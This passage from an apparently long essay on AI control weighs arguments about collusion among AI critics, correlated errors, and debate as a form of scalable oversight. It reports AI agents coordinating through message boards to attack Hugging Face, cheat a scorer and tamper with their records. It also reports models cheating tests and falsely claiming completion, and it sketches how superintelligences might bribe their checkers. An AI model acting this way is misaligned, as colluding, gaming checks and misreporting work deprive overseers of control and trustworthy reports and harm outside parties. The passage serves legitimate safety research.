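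|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Several systems propose competing answers |
| Systems that refuse to join | Partial collusion is enough | One refusal spoils the plan | Any one of several critics can expose a misleading answer |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have different and often opposed objectives |
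| Moves | Repeated and visible to all | Single and mostly unseen | Fixed systems keep no memory of earlier tasks |
| Common knowledge | Every system knows these circumstances | Systems lack much of this knowledge | Each system gets only the information its task requires |
| Communication (added later) | Free between any pair | Only through limited channels | Components have few, carefully chosen links |

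Adding more AI critics helps only if a single objection is enough to expose a deception. Suppose each critic has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a deception, independently of the others. If one objection is enough, the deception gets past five critics 59% of the time, twenty critics 12% of the time, and fifty critics about 0.5% of the time. But if people follow the majority of critics, it gets past twenty almost every time, and adding more makes it even more likely to succeed. Developers who are tired of false alarms might well prefer to follow the majority.

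The calculation also assumes that the critics decide independently. Twenty copies of one model, given the same question, may all speak up or all keep quiet. If so, the chance of silence stays near 90% however many copies there are. In 2019 Drexler wrote that the potential for collusion decreases as the number of actors increases. In the later version he wrote only that more actors "can" make collusion harder, which is easier to defend.

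Repeated interaction matters because it lets AI systems reward and punish one another. In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Drexler cites on collusion, imagines two AI agents that each get a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns 1 point. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the other agent gains 1. An agent that interferes therefore gains a point that day, but the other may retaliate by stopping its thefts every day afterwards, so over many days both do better by letting each other steal.

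Christiano then considered removing the agents' ways of cooperating one at a time, and each time he found another. Agents that meet only once can't punish each other later, but they may be able to commit themselves in advance. If they can't, they might signal through anything that either can observe about the other, or predict each other by simulation. He didn't know whether there were other ways, and designers would have to find them all because the agents would need only one.

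He still doubted that collusion was a general obstacle, because he thought it depended on how developers train the systems. The usual training method adjusts a model slightly after each example, so that it does better on the inputs it received. For convex problems, in which training can't get stuck at a poor solution, a theorem guarantees that

total loss of the trained model ≤ total loss of any fixed alternative on the same inputs + regret

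where loss measures how badly a model does, and the regret grows more slowly than the number of examples. Suppose a critic lets thefts pass in return for later favours. A rival critic that stopped every theft would score better in exactly the same situations, and the theorem gives the rival the benefit of the favours too. Training should therefore push the critic towards stopping thefts.

Training a large neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. Christiano also recognised that training might produce a model that pursues goals of its own and colludes to reach them, though in 2015 he saw little reason to expect this. He agreed with the pessimists that agents with conflicting long-term objectives would probably pursue some compromise among them. His reassurance was about systems trained to do well at an immediate task, and it is weaker for the agents that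 companies now run for days on a single goal.

Drexler agreed with Christiano that nobody had yet stated the argument for robust collusion explicitly enough to assess. This matters because someone who thinks the whole approach hopeless has to show that every arrangement fails, while Drexler needs only one workable arrangement to show that there is "no barrier" to using AI on control problems. But a workable arrangement does little good if developers build something else.

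### Coordination by reasoning about one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than twenty years, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity. This kind of cooperation requires each party to predict what the others will do by reasoning about their code, and people can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence.

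In a much simpler case, two programs that can read each other's code interact only once and exchange no messages. Each follows the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise don't". Both cooperate, and neither would gain from a different rule, because the other would then not cooperate. Limiting AI systems to a single move, as Drexler suggests, therefore doesn't prevent cooperation between systems that can read each other.

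In Yudkowsky's example, one AI system designs tiny machines and another checks the designs. The designer's hidden goal is to make as many staples as possible, and the checker's is to make paperclips. The designer can't tell what the checker's goal is, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. A checker able to verify the commitment then has a reason to approve a dangerous design. Yudkowsky also gives a version without such commitments. The designer hides code for a new superintelligence in its design, and this superintelligence would divide the universe between designer and checker. A superhuman checker could read the code and see that the offer was genuine.

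Drexler answered an earlier form of this worry in a 2019 footnote. He argued that if superintelligent systems could infer from very little information that others like themselves exist, they would also infer that there are superintelligent systems unlike themselves, including competitors and adversarial judges. They would then recognise that collusion is risky or infeasible.

This is a good answer if the judges are bound to report what they find. But in Yudkowsky's example, the designer knows about the judge and offers it half the universe to keep quiet. The judge deters collusion only if it would refuse, so the dispute is largely about what the judge stands to gain. Suppose the judge's choices depend only on earning 1 point for each real flaw it reports. Half the universe is worth nothing to it, so the designer has nothing to bargain with. But if the judge has a far-reaching goal, and half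 the universe is worth a million points to it, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it is worth 1,000 points, and the judge will keep quiet.

Developers could also give the designer and the critic opposite scores, as Christiano suggested. If the designer gains a point whenever the critic loses one, their scores always add up to zero, so no deal can leave both better off. He pointed out that the opposition would never be perfect, because both systems might gain by changing the set-up itself.

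Yudkowsky's argument also requires a checker that can verify promises, and he explicitly excludes human-level intelligences from the version that involves commitments. In the same list, he describes current models as "giant inscrutable matrices". An AI system would have to understand such a model extremely well before it could rely on the model's promise. Superintelligent systems might manage this, but assuming they could is a strong assumption. Copies of one model may not need that understanding, since each can roughly predict what the others will do from what it would do itself.

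Yudkowsky seems right about groups in which every system has far-reaching goals and can verify the others' promises. Drexler seems right about groups that include at least one capable critic with no such goals, provided that people act on its objections. But Drexler wanted a method that works with components nobody trusts, and this one needs a component that people can trust in at least one respect. He moved some way towards accepting this in the later version of section 20, which is about "imperfectly aligned" systems. He writes there that checks among several systems can build on whatever partial success developers have with each one.

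### The attack on Hugging Face

Christiano and Yudkowsky were mostly concerned with subtle kinds of cooperation, such as commitments and simulations. In July 2026, many AI agents cooperated by sending one another messages. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and many of the agents working on them looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one agent set up what became the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents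 were using it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

The agents divided up the work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that it had taken over from the board's founder, whose computing budget was running low. Other agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but would give the rest useful information. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator recalls hearing beforehand that agents were "leaving notes" for one another and suspecting that the reports were garbled. But the investigators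 found several active communication platforms.

The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer. OpenAI had not set them to check one another, so this was not quite deceptive collusion in the sense that matters for Drexler's argument. In the cases METR examined, the agents' written reasoning about tampering with records was always about the scorer, never about people. They did not find a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. But the agents did cooperate against the intentions of the people running them, and Drexler's conditions are supposed to predict when that will happen.

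The large number of agents did not prevent collusion. Drexler expected collusion to be harder in large groups because everyone has to join, but here a small share of the agents was enough, and the others could carry on with their tasks. A larger group also makes it more likely that at least one agent will start. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of founding a message board, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one would do so.

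The plan also didn't need every agent to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined. At most about 50 didn't, and the attack went ahead without them. In Drexler's design, any one of them could have been a critic whose objection would have stopped the attack, but OpenAI had given none of them that job.

The agents were very similar. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and Redwood Research estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%. The agents were all taking the same test, and those with impossible tasks all aimed to fool the scorer. Agents with identical tasks sometimes teamed up with what they called their "exact duplicates". They may also have shared relevant experience, since OpenAI has said its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since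 May.

OpenAI had tried to restrict communication, and failed. This affects more than one row of the table, because Drexler assumed from the start that developers can control what information reaches an AI system, which he thought followed from the nature of digital systems. They can in principle, but the agents in this incident had to use shared software infrastructure, and OpenAI did not isolate them well enough.

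Once the agents could communicate, they also interacted repeatedly and could see one another's actions. They worked for days, answered one another's requests and developed rules for sharing equipment, though they sometimes came into conflict. The board also weakened forgetfulness as a safeguard, because an agent that lost its memory could still read what others, or its earlier self, had posted. Agents also used these posts to pass work on to one another.

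The board also created common knowledge, because a new agent could read what the others were trying to do and see that they were helping one another. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR found that they joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". They did not need to verify a promise or read another agent's code to do this.

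Every condition except the number of agents favoured collusion, and the agents more or less colluded. This supports Drexler's account of what makes collusion likely. It is also a warning about similar agents, because these systems began cooperating on this scale within days, without being asked.

The incident is much weaker evidence about how diverse critics would behave. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement shows that different models can cooperate, not only copies of one model, but both models came from OpenAI and had the same kind of task. A better test would use critics from different developers, trained on different data and scored on exposing one another. If those critics also colluded, that would seriously weaken Drexler's argument.

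The incident counts more strongly against Drexler's view of which arrangements are natural. In 2019 he called the conditions that favour collusion "neither necessary nor desirable". OpenAI presumably didn't want those conditions, but running many copies of one model on similar tasks is cheap and convenient, and any company that does so ends up with similar systems without choosing to. Drexler could fairly reply that a capability test isn't a system of checks and balances. Even so, the conditions he relies on to prevent collusion would take deliberate effort to achieve, and someone would have to keep confirming that they held.

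The agents also made a large mistake together. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they held back because they believed the scorer would examine their method. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented this check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it, and their constant communication didn't correct the error.

### Errors without collusion

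Correlated errors are mistakes that several systems share, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Systems can make these errors without communicating or having a secret goal. Five honest critics, for example, may all approve a dangerous design because none of them can detect its flaw.

Suppose that each of five critics catches a serious flaw 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it with probability

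0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

or about 1% of the time. Now suppose that 30% of flaws fall in a blind spot that all five share. To keep the same individual rate of 60%, each critic must catch about 86% of the remaining flaws. All five then miss a flaw with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.143⁵ ≈ 0.30

or about 30% of the time. Tests of each critic alone would give the same result in both cases, although the group is thirty times as likely to fail in the second. More critics of the same sort don't help, because even a thousand of them would miss the 30% of flaws in the blind spot.

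Agreement among the critics then means much less. Say that one design in five has a serious flaw, and that the critics never object to a sound one. If all five approve a design, the chance that it is flawed falls to about 0.3% when their errors are independent, but only to about 7% when they share the blind spot. (The same difficulty affects people who combine several safety studies of one system.)

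The 30% might also be too low when the designer is a copy of the critics. A designer that checks its own work will remove the flaws it can find, so the remaining flaws are disproportionately ones it can't find, and its copies probably can't find them either.

Studies of language models have found a good deal of overlap in their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for this:

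similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. For two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, it is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is about 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.)

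Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. This is a problem for plans that rely on superintelligent critics, because the critics best able to follow a difficult design may also be the most likely to miss the same errors as its designer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked at random among three wrong options. Models with the same developer or a similar design had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers differed, so using critics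 from several companies may provide less diversity than it seems.

These results come largely from test questions with known answers, which is a different task from finding flaws in a new AI system. Part of the overlap may also come from mistakes in the tests. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error, and this will affect the best models most. The trend would be more worrying if it also appeared on realistic safety work with carefully checked answers. Drexler would also want developers to deliberately train models to have different weaknesses, but the models in these studies were mostly general-purpose and hadn't been trained that way.

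The Hugging Face investigators had too little time to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them for evidence, even though the same model had taken part in the incident. It missed several cases in which agents had tampered with their records, which METR attributes mainly to the complexity of the tampering. That would be an honest error rather than collusion, but using more copies of the model wouldn't fix it, because they would all fail to follow the same complicated tricks.

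Some safeguards against collusion do nothing about correlated errors. Developers can isolate AI critics, erase their memories and reward them for exposing one another, but these measures won't help the critics find flaws that they all tend to miss. Correlated errors are easier to measure than collusion, though. Developers can plant known flaws in a set of designs and record which critics miss which ones. This test will reveal weaknesses that honest critics share, at least for the kinds of flaw that developers know how to plant, but colluding critics might behave well throughout it.

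Diversity helps against both problems, and even one different critic can make a large difference. The five critics with the shared blind spot together miss 30% of flaws. Adding a critic built differently enough that its errors are independent of theirs would lower that to 12% if it catches 60% of flaws, and to 21% if it catches only 30%. A developer with money for one more critic should therefore choose the weak but different one over another copy of the best, as long as someone takes its objections seriously when no other critic objects.

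## Whether people can tell a good safety result from a bad one

When an AI critic objects to a design, somebody still has to judge whether the objection is right. Drexler assumes that people can do this, and that it is easier than producing the design themselves.

For some problems, people can easily check an answer even if finding it takes much more work. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 24 divisions to factor 8,633 into 89 × 97, but anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The check works no matter who supplied the answer, or why. How far people can rely on AI for safety research depends largely on how much of that research is this easy to check.

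### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematical proof is the most favourable case. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a checking program confirms that each line either is an agreed starting assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. The checker only has to apply these rules, so it can be short enough for people to inspect very thoroughly. If a sound checker accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the starting assumptions, even if the proof was written by a superintelligent AI trying to deceive people.

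Programmers can use the same method on software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification to guard against crashes and unsafe operations. Such work used to take an enormous amount of skilled labour. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), AI coding agents could now make it practical on a much larger scale, for example to prove that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems. Capable AI would then be helping with control problems without anybody having to trust it.

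However, the proof covers only what the specification states. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system could prove that it does. The programmer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, but nobody can yet write a specification of "safe" that closes all such gaps.

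*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) says that proving an AI system safe would require people to write a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. The proof would then show that the system meets the specification in that model, even if nobody understood how the system worked inside. Engineers can model the machine that runs a sorting program because they know how it behaves, but an AI system may act among people and institutions that nobody can model precisely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under its stated assumptions, but that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. So proofs can secure the computers around an AI system much sooner than they can show that the system itself is safe.

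### The argument from fuzzy tasks

Proving a theorem is a crisp task because it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though few people could define exactly what makes it one. The difficult tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge.

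Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that safety research contains many such tasks. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence to estimate how likely it is that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy that generation and use it to help study its successor.

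Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will fail to make the next generation of AI safe but believe they have succeeded. They set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to do this, because people would then at least know that they had failed. They also set sabotage aside and assume that the first AI agents doing the research don't scheme.

Bowkis and colleagues start from the claim that nobody can produce an overall safety assessment without doing fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on models with deliberate flaws, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system and how the separate results fit together. As evidence that experts can be wrong about such judgments for a long time, Bowkis and colleagues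 mention the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists abandoned it only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he writes that a lot of empirical alignment work looks to him like normal science, which people have a pretty good record of evaluating. His view may be closer to that of Bowkis and colleagues than it seems. Experience with normal science mainly helps reviewers judge whether an experiment was sound. They can often do that for experiments on today's models and still have little idea whether the results will hold for a much more capable model.

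Bowkis and colleagues claim that people will find errors harder to spot in AI-made research than in human research. Their five reasons differ a good deal in strength.

Optimisation for approval matters most for the near future. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 of the errors. Developers train the system on the reviewers' verdicts, and it stops making 75 of the errors they caught. Reviewers now find only 5 errors and think the work is far better, but the 20 they never noticed are still there. In this example, training hasn't made the research worse, but it has made the reviewers' experience a poor guide to the errors that remain. If the system also learns to make wrong results look right, the number of unnoticed errors will grow.

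AI systems may also make alien mistakes, which people don't look for because people rarely make them. For example, an AI doing research might put the word "scheming" in a test file's name, revealing to the model that it is being tested. Such mistakes seem easier to deal with than errors shaped by approval, since reviewers can check for them once somebody has noticed one.

Many copies of one AI model can share blind spots, just as AI critics can, so their mistakes may be correlated. The problem gets worse if agents produce thousands of studies, because reviewers then have to hurry and keep track of more possible connections between the studies.

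The remaining reason is that a solution for superintelligent systems may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all. This is the most speculative of the five. People could protect themselves from errors in such arguments by refusing to rely on them, but they would also lose the AI's help.

Current models present failures as successes. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. The developers detected this dishonest work, so the figures don't show that people would miss it. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch.

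Finally, they argue that people may discover a wrong safety assessment too late to correct it. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Developers who want a more capable model can train one, run a benchmark and try again if the score is poor. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* contrasts this with alignment, where nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the model. The argument is stronger for more capable systems. OpenAI could still investigate what its agents had done and change its practices after the attack on Hugging Face, but the argument is about a generation of systems that people could no longer stop.

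### Ten studies that share an assumption

Every study behind a safety assessment can be free of mistakes and the assessment can still be badly wrong. Suppose researchers start out thinking that an AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 1. They run ten studies. A safe system passes every study, and an unsafe one passes each study half the time, so each pass doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the studies are independent and the system passes them all, the odds become

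1 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one shared assumption, so that an unsafe system that passes one of them passes them all. Ten passes then contain no more information than one. The odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is one in three.

Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Say there is a 90% chance that the shared assumption is true, in which case the studies are independent, and a 10% chance that it is false, in which case an unsafe system passes everything. The chance that an unsafe system passes all ten studies is

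0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

which makes the odds of safety about 10 to 1. A thousand more studies of the same kind could never raise them above 10 to 1, because the studies can't reduce the 10% chance that the assumption is false. One further study that didn't depend on the assumption would raise the odds to about 20 to 1. Cheap AI labour is therefore worth much less if it produces more studies of the same kind than if it finds a different way to test the system.

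Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI models take on personas. Researchers could allow for that overlap because they can see it. Other overlaps, such as a bias that several agents picked up from the same training, would be hard to notice. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculations, but if an AI agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice.

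On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter replying to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary of the paper, compares this to the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts estimated how correlated the risks were using data from a period when house prices only rose. Their mathematics was sound for that period, but their estimate of the total risk was disastrously wrong when prices fell.

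Another commenter thinks that Bowkis and colleagues exaggerate the danger of overconfidence. The commenter argues that people will know some AI-made research is poor and will give all of it less weight, so millions of AI-made papers may persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones would. AI would then help less than you'd expect from the amount of research it produces, but it wouldn't mislead people into disaster. Careful readers plausibly do behave this way, but they have to discount the body of work as a whole. Someone who discounts each of the ten studies separately, so that each multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2, still ends up with odds of about 58 to 1.

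A commenter who works on testing machines such as robots replies that part of the task is less fuzzy than it looks. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests have covered, and search for kinds they left out. This reduces how much people have to judge by eye, but the commenter concedes that it doesn't help with correlated evidence, or with systems that behave differently because someone is measuring them.

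### Learning from tasks that people can check

If people can't judge AI work on the hardest tasks, developers might train AI systems on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, which researchers call generalisation. For example, developers want a system that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, but they can't reliably tell a good design from a bad one. They can instead train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can check each prediction against the actual result.

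Some of the skill seems likely to carry over, since both tasks require understanding why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the system may only become good at predicting bad tests. People also can't measure how much of the skill has carried over unless they can judge work on the harder task, and if they could do that, they would hardly need the easier one. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result or find better ways of judging work on the harder task, which is the purpose of scalable oversight.

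### How debate is supposed to work

Debate is the method of scalable oversight that researchers have studied most. Geoffrey Irving, one of the four people who wrote the paper on fuzzy tasks, proposed it in 2018 with Christiano and Dario Amodei. In outline, it works like this:

1. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question that is too hard for the judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system.
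2. One system supports its answer with several smaller claims. Its opponent chooses the claim that looks weakest and attacks it.
3. The first system defends that claim with still smaller ones, and the opponent attacks again.
4. The debate eventually reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to check.
5. The judge picks a winner. Developers reward the winner at the loser's expense, so that training favours arguments that survive attack.

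Debate can save a judge a great deal of effort. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones for six levels, the argument has a million claims at the bottom, but the judge follows one path down and checks only one of them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) formalizes this idea by counting how much of a debate the judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that a small part can be enough even for complex questions.

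All this assumes that the honest system can find the false claim. A dishonest system might build what theorists call an obfuscated argument, one so long and tangled that its opponent knows it is wrong but can't locate the error. A newer version of debate, in which one system argues and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, deals with part of the problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the result as showing that honest debaters can win with about as much computing power as dishonest ones, provided that the argument is stable. An argument is stable, roughly, if tiny errors in the estimates don't change its conclusion.

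These proofs also tend to treat the judge as a reliable procedure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption in a simpler setup, where a person questions one AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check. Nobody can derive those rates from theory, so researchers have to measure how judges behave.

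### Debate with answers that researchers already know

Early experiments often hid a text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that debate helped in these conditions, but the debaters may have helped mainly by finding relevant quotations. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading separate cases for each side, written by systems that never saw each other's arguments. This suggests that the judges gained little from the systems' attempts to refute each other.

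In more recent experiments, the judge sees all the information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One AI system proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer also argued for its answer with nobody replying. Adding the critic improved the judge's score, which averages how well it identifies right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

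In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. If it holds, a growing gap in ability between critic and judge would give the critic more to offer but make its claims harder for the judge to check.

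Training is a harder test of the judge than a single debate, because the debaters can learn what the judge falls for. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training a model to convince a weaker AI judge that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. They used the known correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model's rewards went up while its accuracy went down, because it had learned to make wrong solutions look right. This is the harmful kind of optimisation for approval that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

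When Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to also act as a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because nobody in safety research has correct answers to check against. Without them, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and stop training at that point.

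The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. So debate reduced a control problem here, but it created a smaller one that people had to notice and fix.

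### When people are the judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people who judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. They arranged for roughly half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, the share stayed at about 50%.

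Debate clearly helped these judges, but more than four in ten of their choices were still wrong after it. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. This complicates plans to automate the whole process, because human judges gained more from debate but are slow and expensive.

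How a debater argues can also sway people's judgement. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective puzzles. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to appeal to common biases, sometimes for the side accusing the culprit and sometimes for the side accusing an innocent suspect. This moved judgements towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2).

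Liu and colleagues used only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI models, so the figure may be too high for ordinary debates. But the DeepMind experiment showed that training also selects for whatever sways the judge, and training can continue for thousands of rounds. Good judges would need protection against this, such as opponents who point out the trick.

A different approach is to have the AI systems cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports better results than debate, especially with much weaker judges, when AI advisers work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. The judge then doesn't have to see through two skilled persuaders. But without opposed interests, the advisers are more likely to collude, so the approach seems better suited to honest systems that make mistakes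 than to systems that might scheme.

### As the gap grows

People won't always be overseeing systems only slightly more capable than their tools. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success changes with the gap. They had AI models play games in which one player oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They gave each model a rating in both roles, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, then

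chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. It wins about 24% of the time if it is 200 points behind, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800.

A model's rating in a particular game may rise faster or slower than its general ability, so Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating the two. They then estimated how well oversight would work across a gap of 400 points in general ability, allowing for intermediate steps in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rate was 13.5% for finding a secret traitor in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding a hidden flaw in a program, and 9.4% for preventing an AI system's escape in a simulated crisis. For debate it was 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

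Intermediate steps help in some of these games, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time. These estimates are rough because the games are simple, Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and the results depend on extending fitted lines. More hopefully, in most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. How quickly oversight fails therefore depends partly on the method, which people can choose.

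### The judgements that remain

Bowkis and colleagues identify two gaps in using scalable oversight to produce safety assessments. Breaking a fuzzy task into smaller ones leaves some that still need judgement, and current methods can't properly combine the results when they are uncertain and correlated.

The experiments narrow the judgement gap only a little, because in each case the researchers knew the correct answer, whether it was the solution to a mathematics problem or the name of a culprit. A safety assessment depends on questions such as how relevant an experiment on one flawed model is to the next generation, and experts may disagree about that even after a long debate. Carro and colleagues show that debate can correct people's false beliefs about facts, but nobody has shown that it can correct their judgements of relevance. Breaking the task into smaller judgements is still useful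 if they are easier than the original one, but that is also untested for safety research.

None of the experiments asked a judge to combine several uncertain results that might share a flaw, so they don't show how well people can judge correlated evidence. Debate in its original form suits a chain of deductions, in which one false step defeats the whole argument, but the ten studies contain no false step. A good critic could still help by pointing out the assumption the studies share, but the judge would then have to decide how likely that assumption is to be false. If the judge says 1%, the odds of safety are about 91 to 1. At 10% they are 10 to 1, and at 50% they are 2 to 1. Two careful people could therefore agree about every study, hear the same debate and still disagree about whether to deploy the system.

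## What AI systems have so far contributed to making AI safer

Weighing a whole body of safety evidence may be the hardest job people could give an AI system, but much safety research is more routine. For example, a developer notices that a model flatters its users, trains it to stop, and tests whether the training worked. In 2026, researchers began giving this sort of work to AI agents, and the results are the best evidence so far for Drexler's claim.

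### Training away ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to train bad behaviour out of other models. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Most of the models they tried to improve were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

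For each failure, the work went like this:

1. Four agents read the published research and wrote a shared survey of it.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, started work in parallel. Each one picked a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. AI monitors compared the code with the paper and with a set of rules. For example, an agent could not train on the tests' own questions or copy the behaviour of a more capable model.
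4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the score where all five agents could see it.
6. The agents kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

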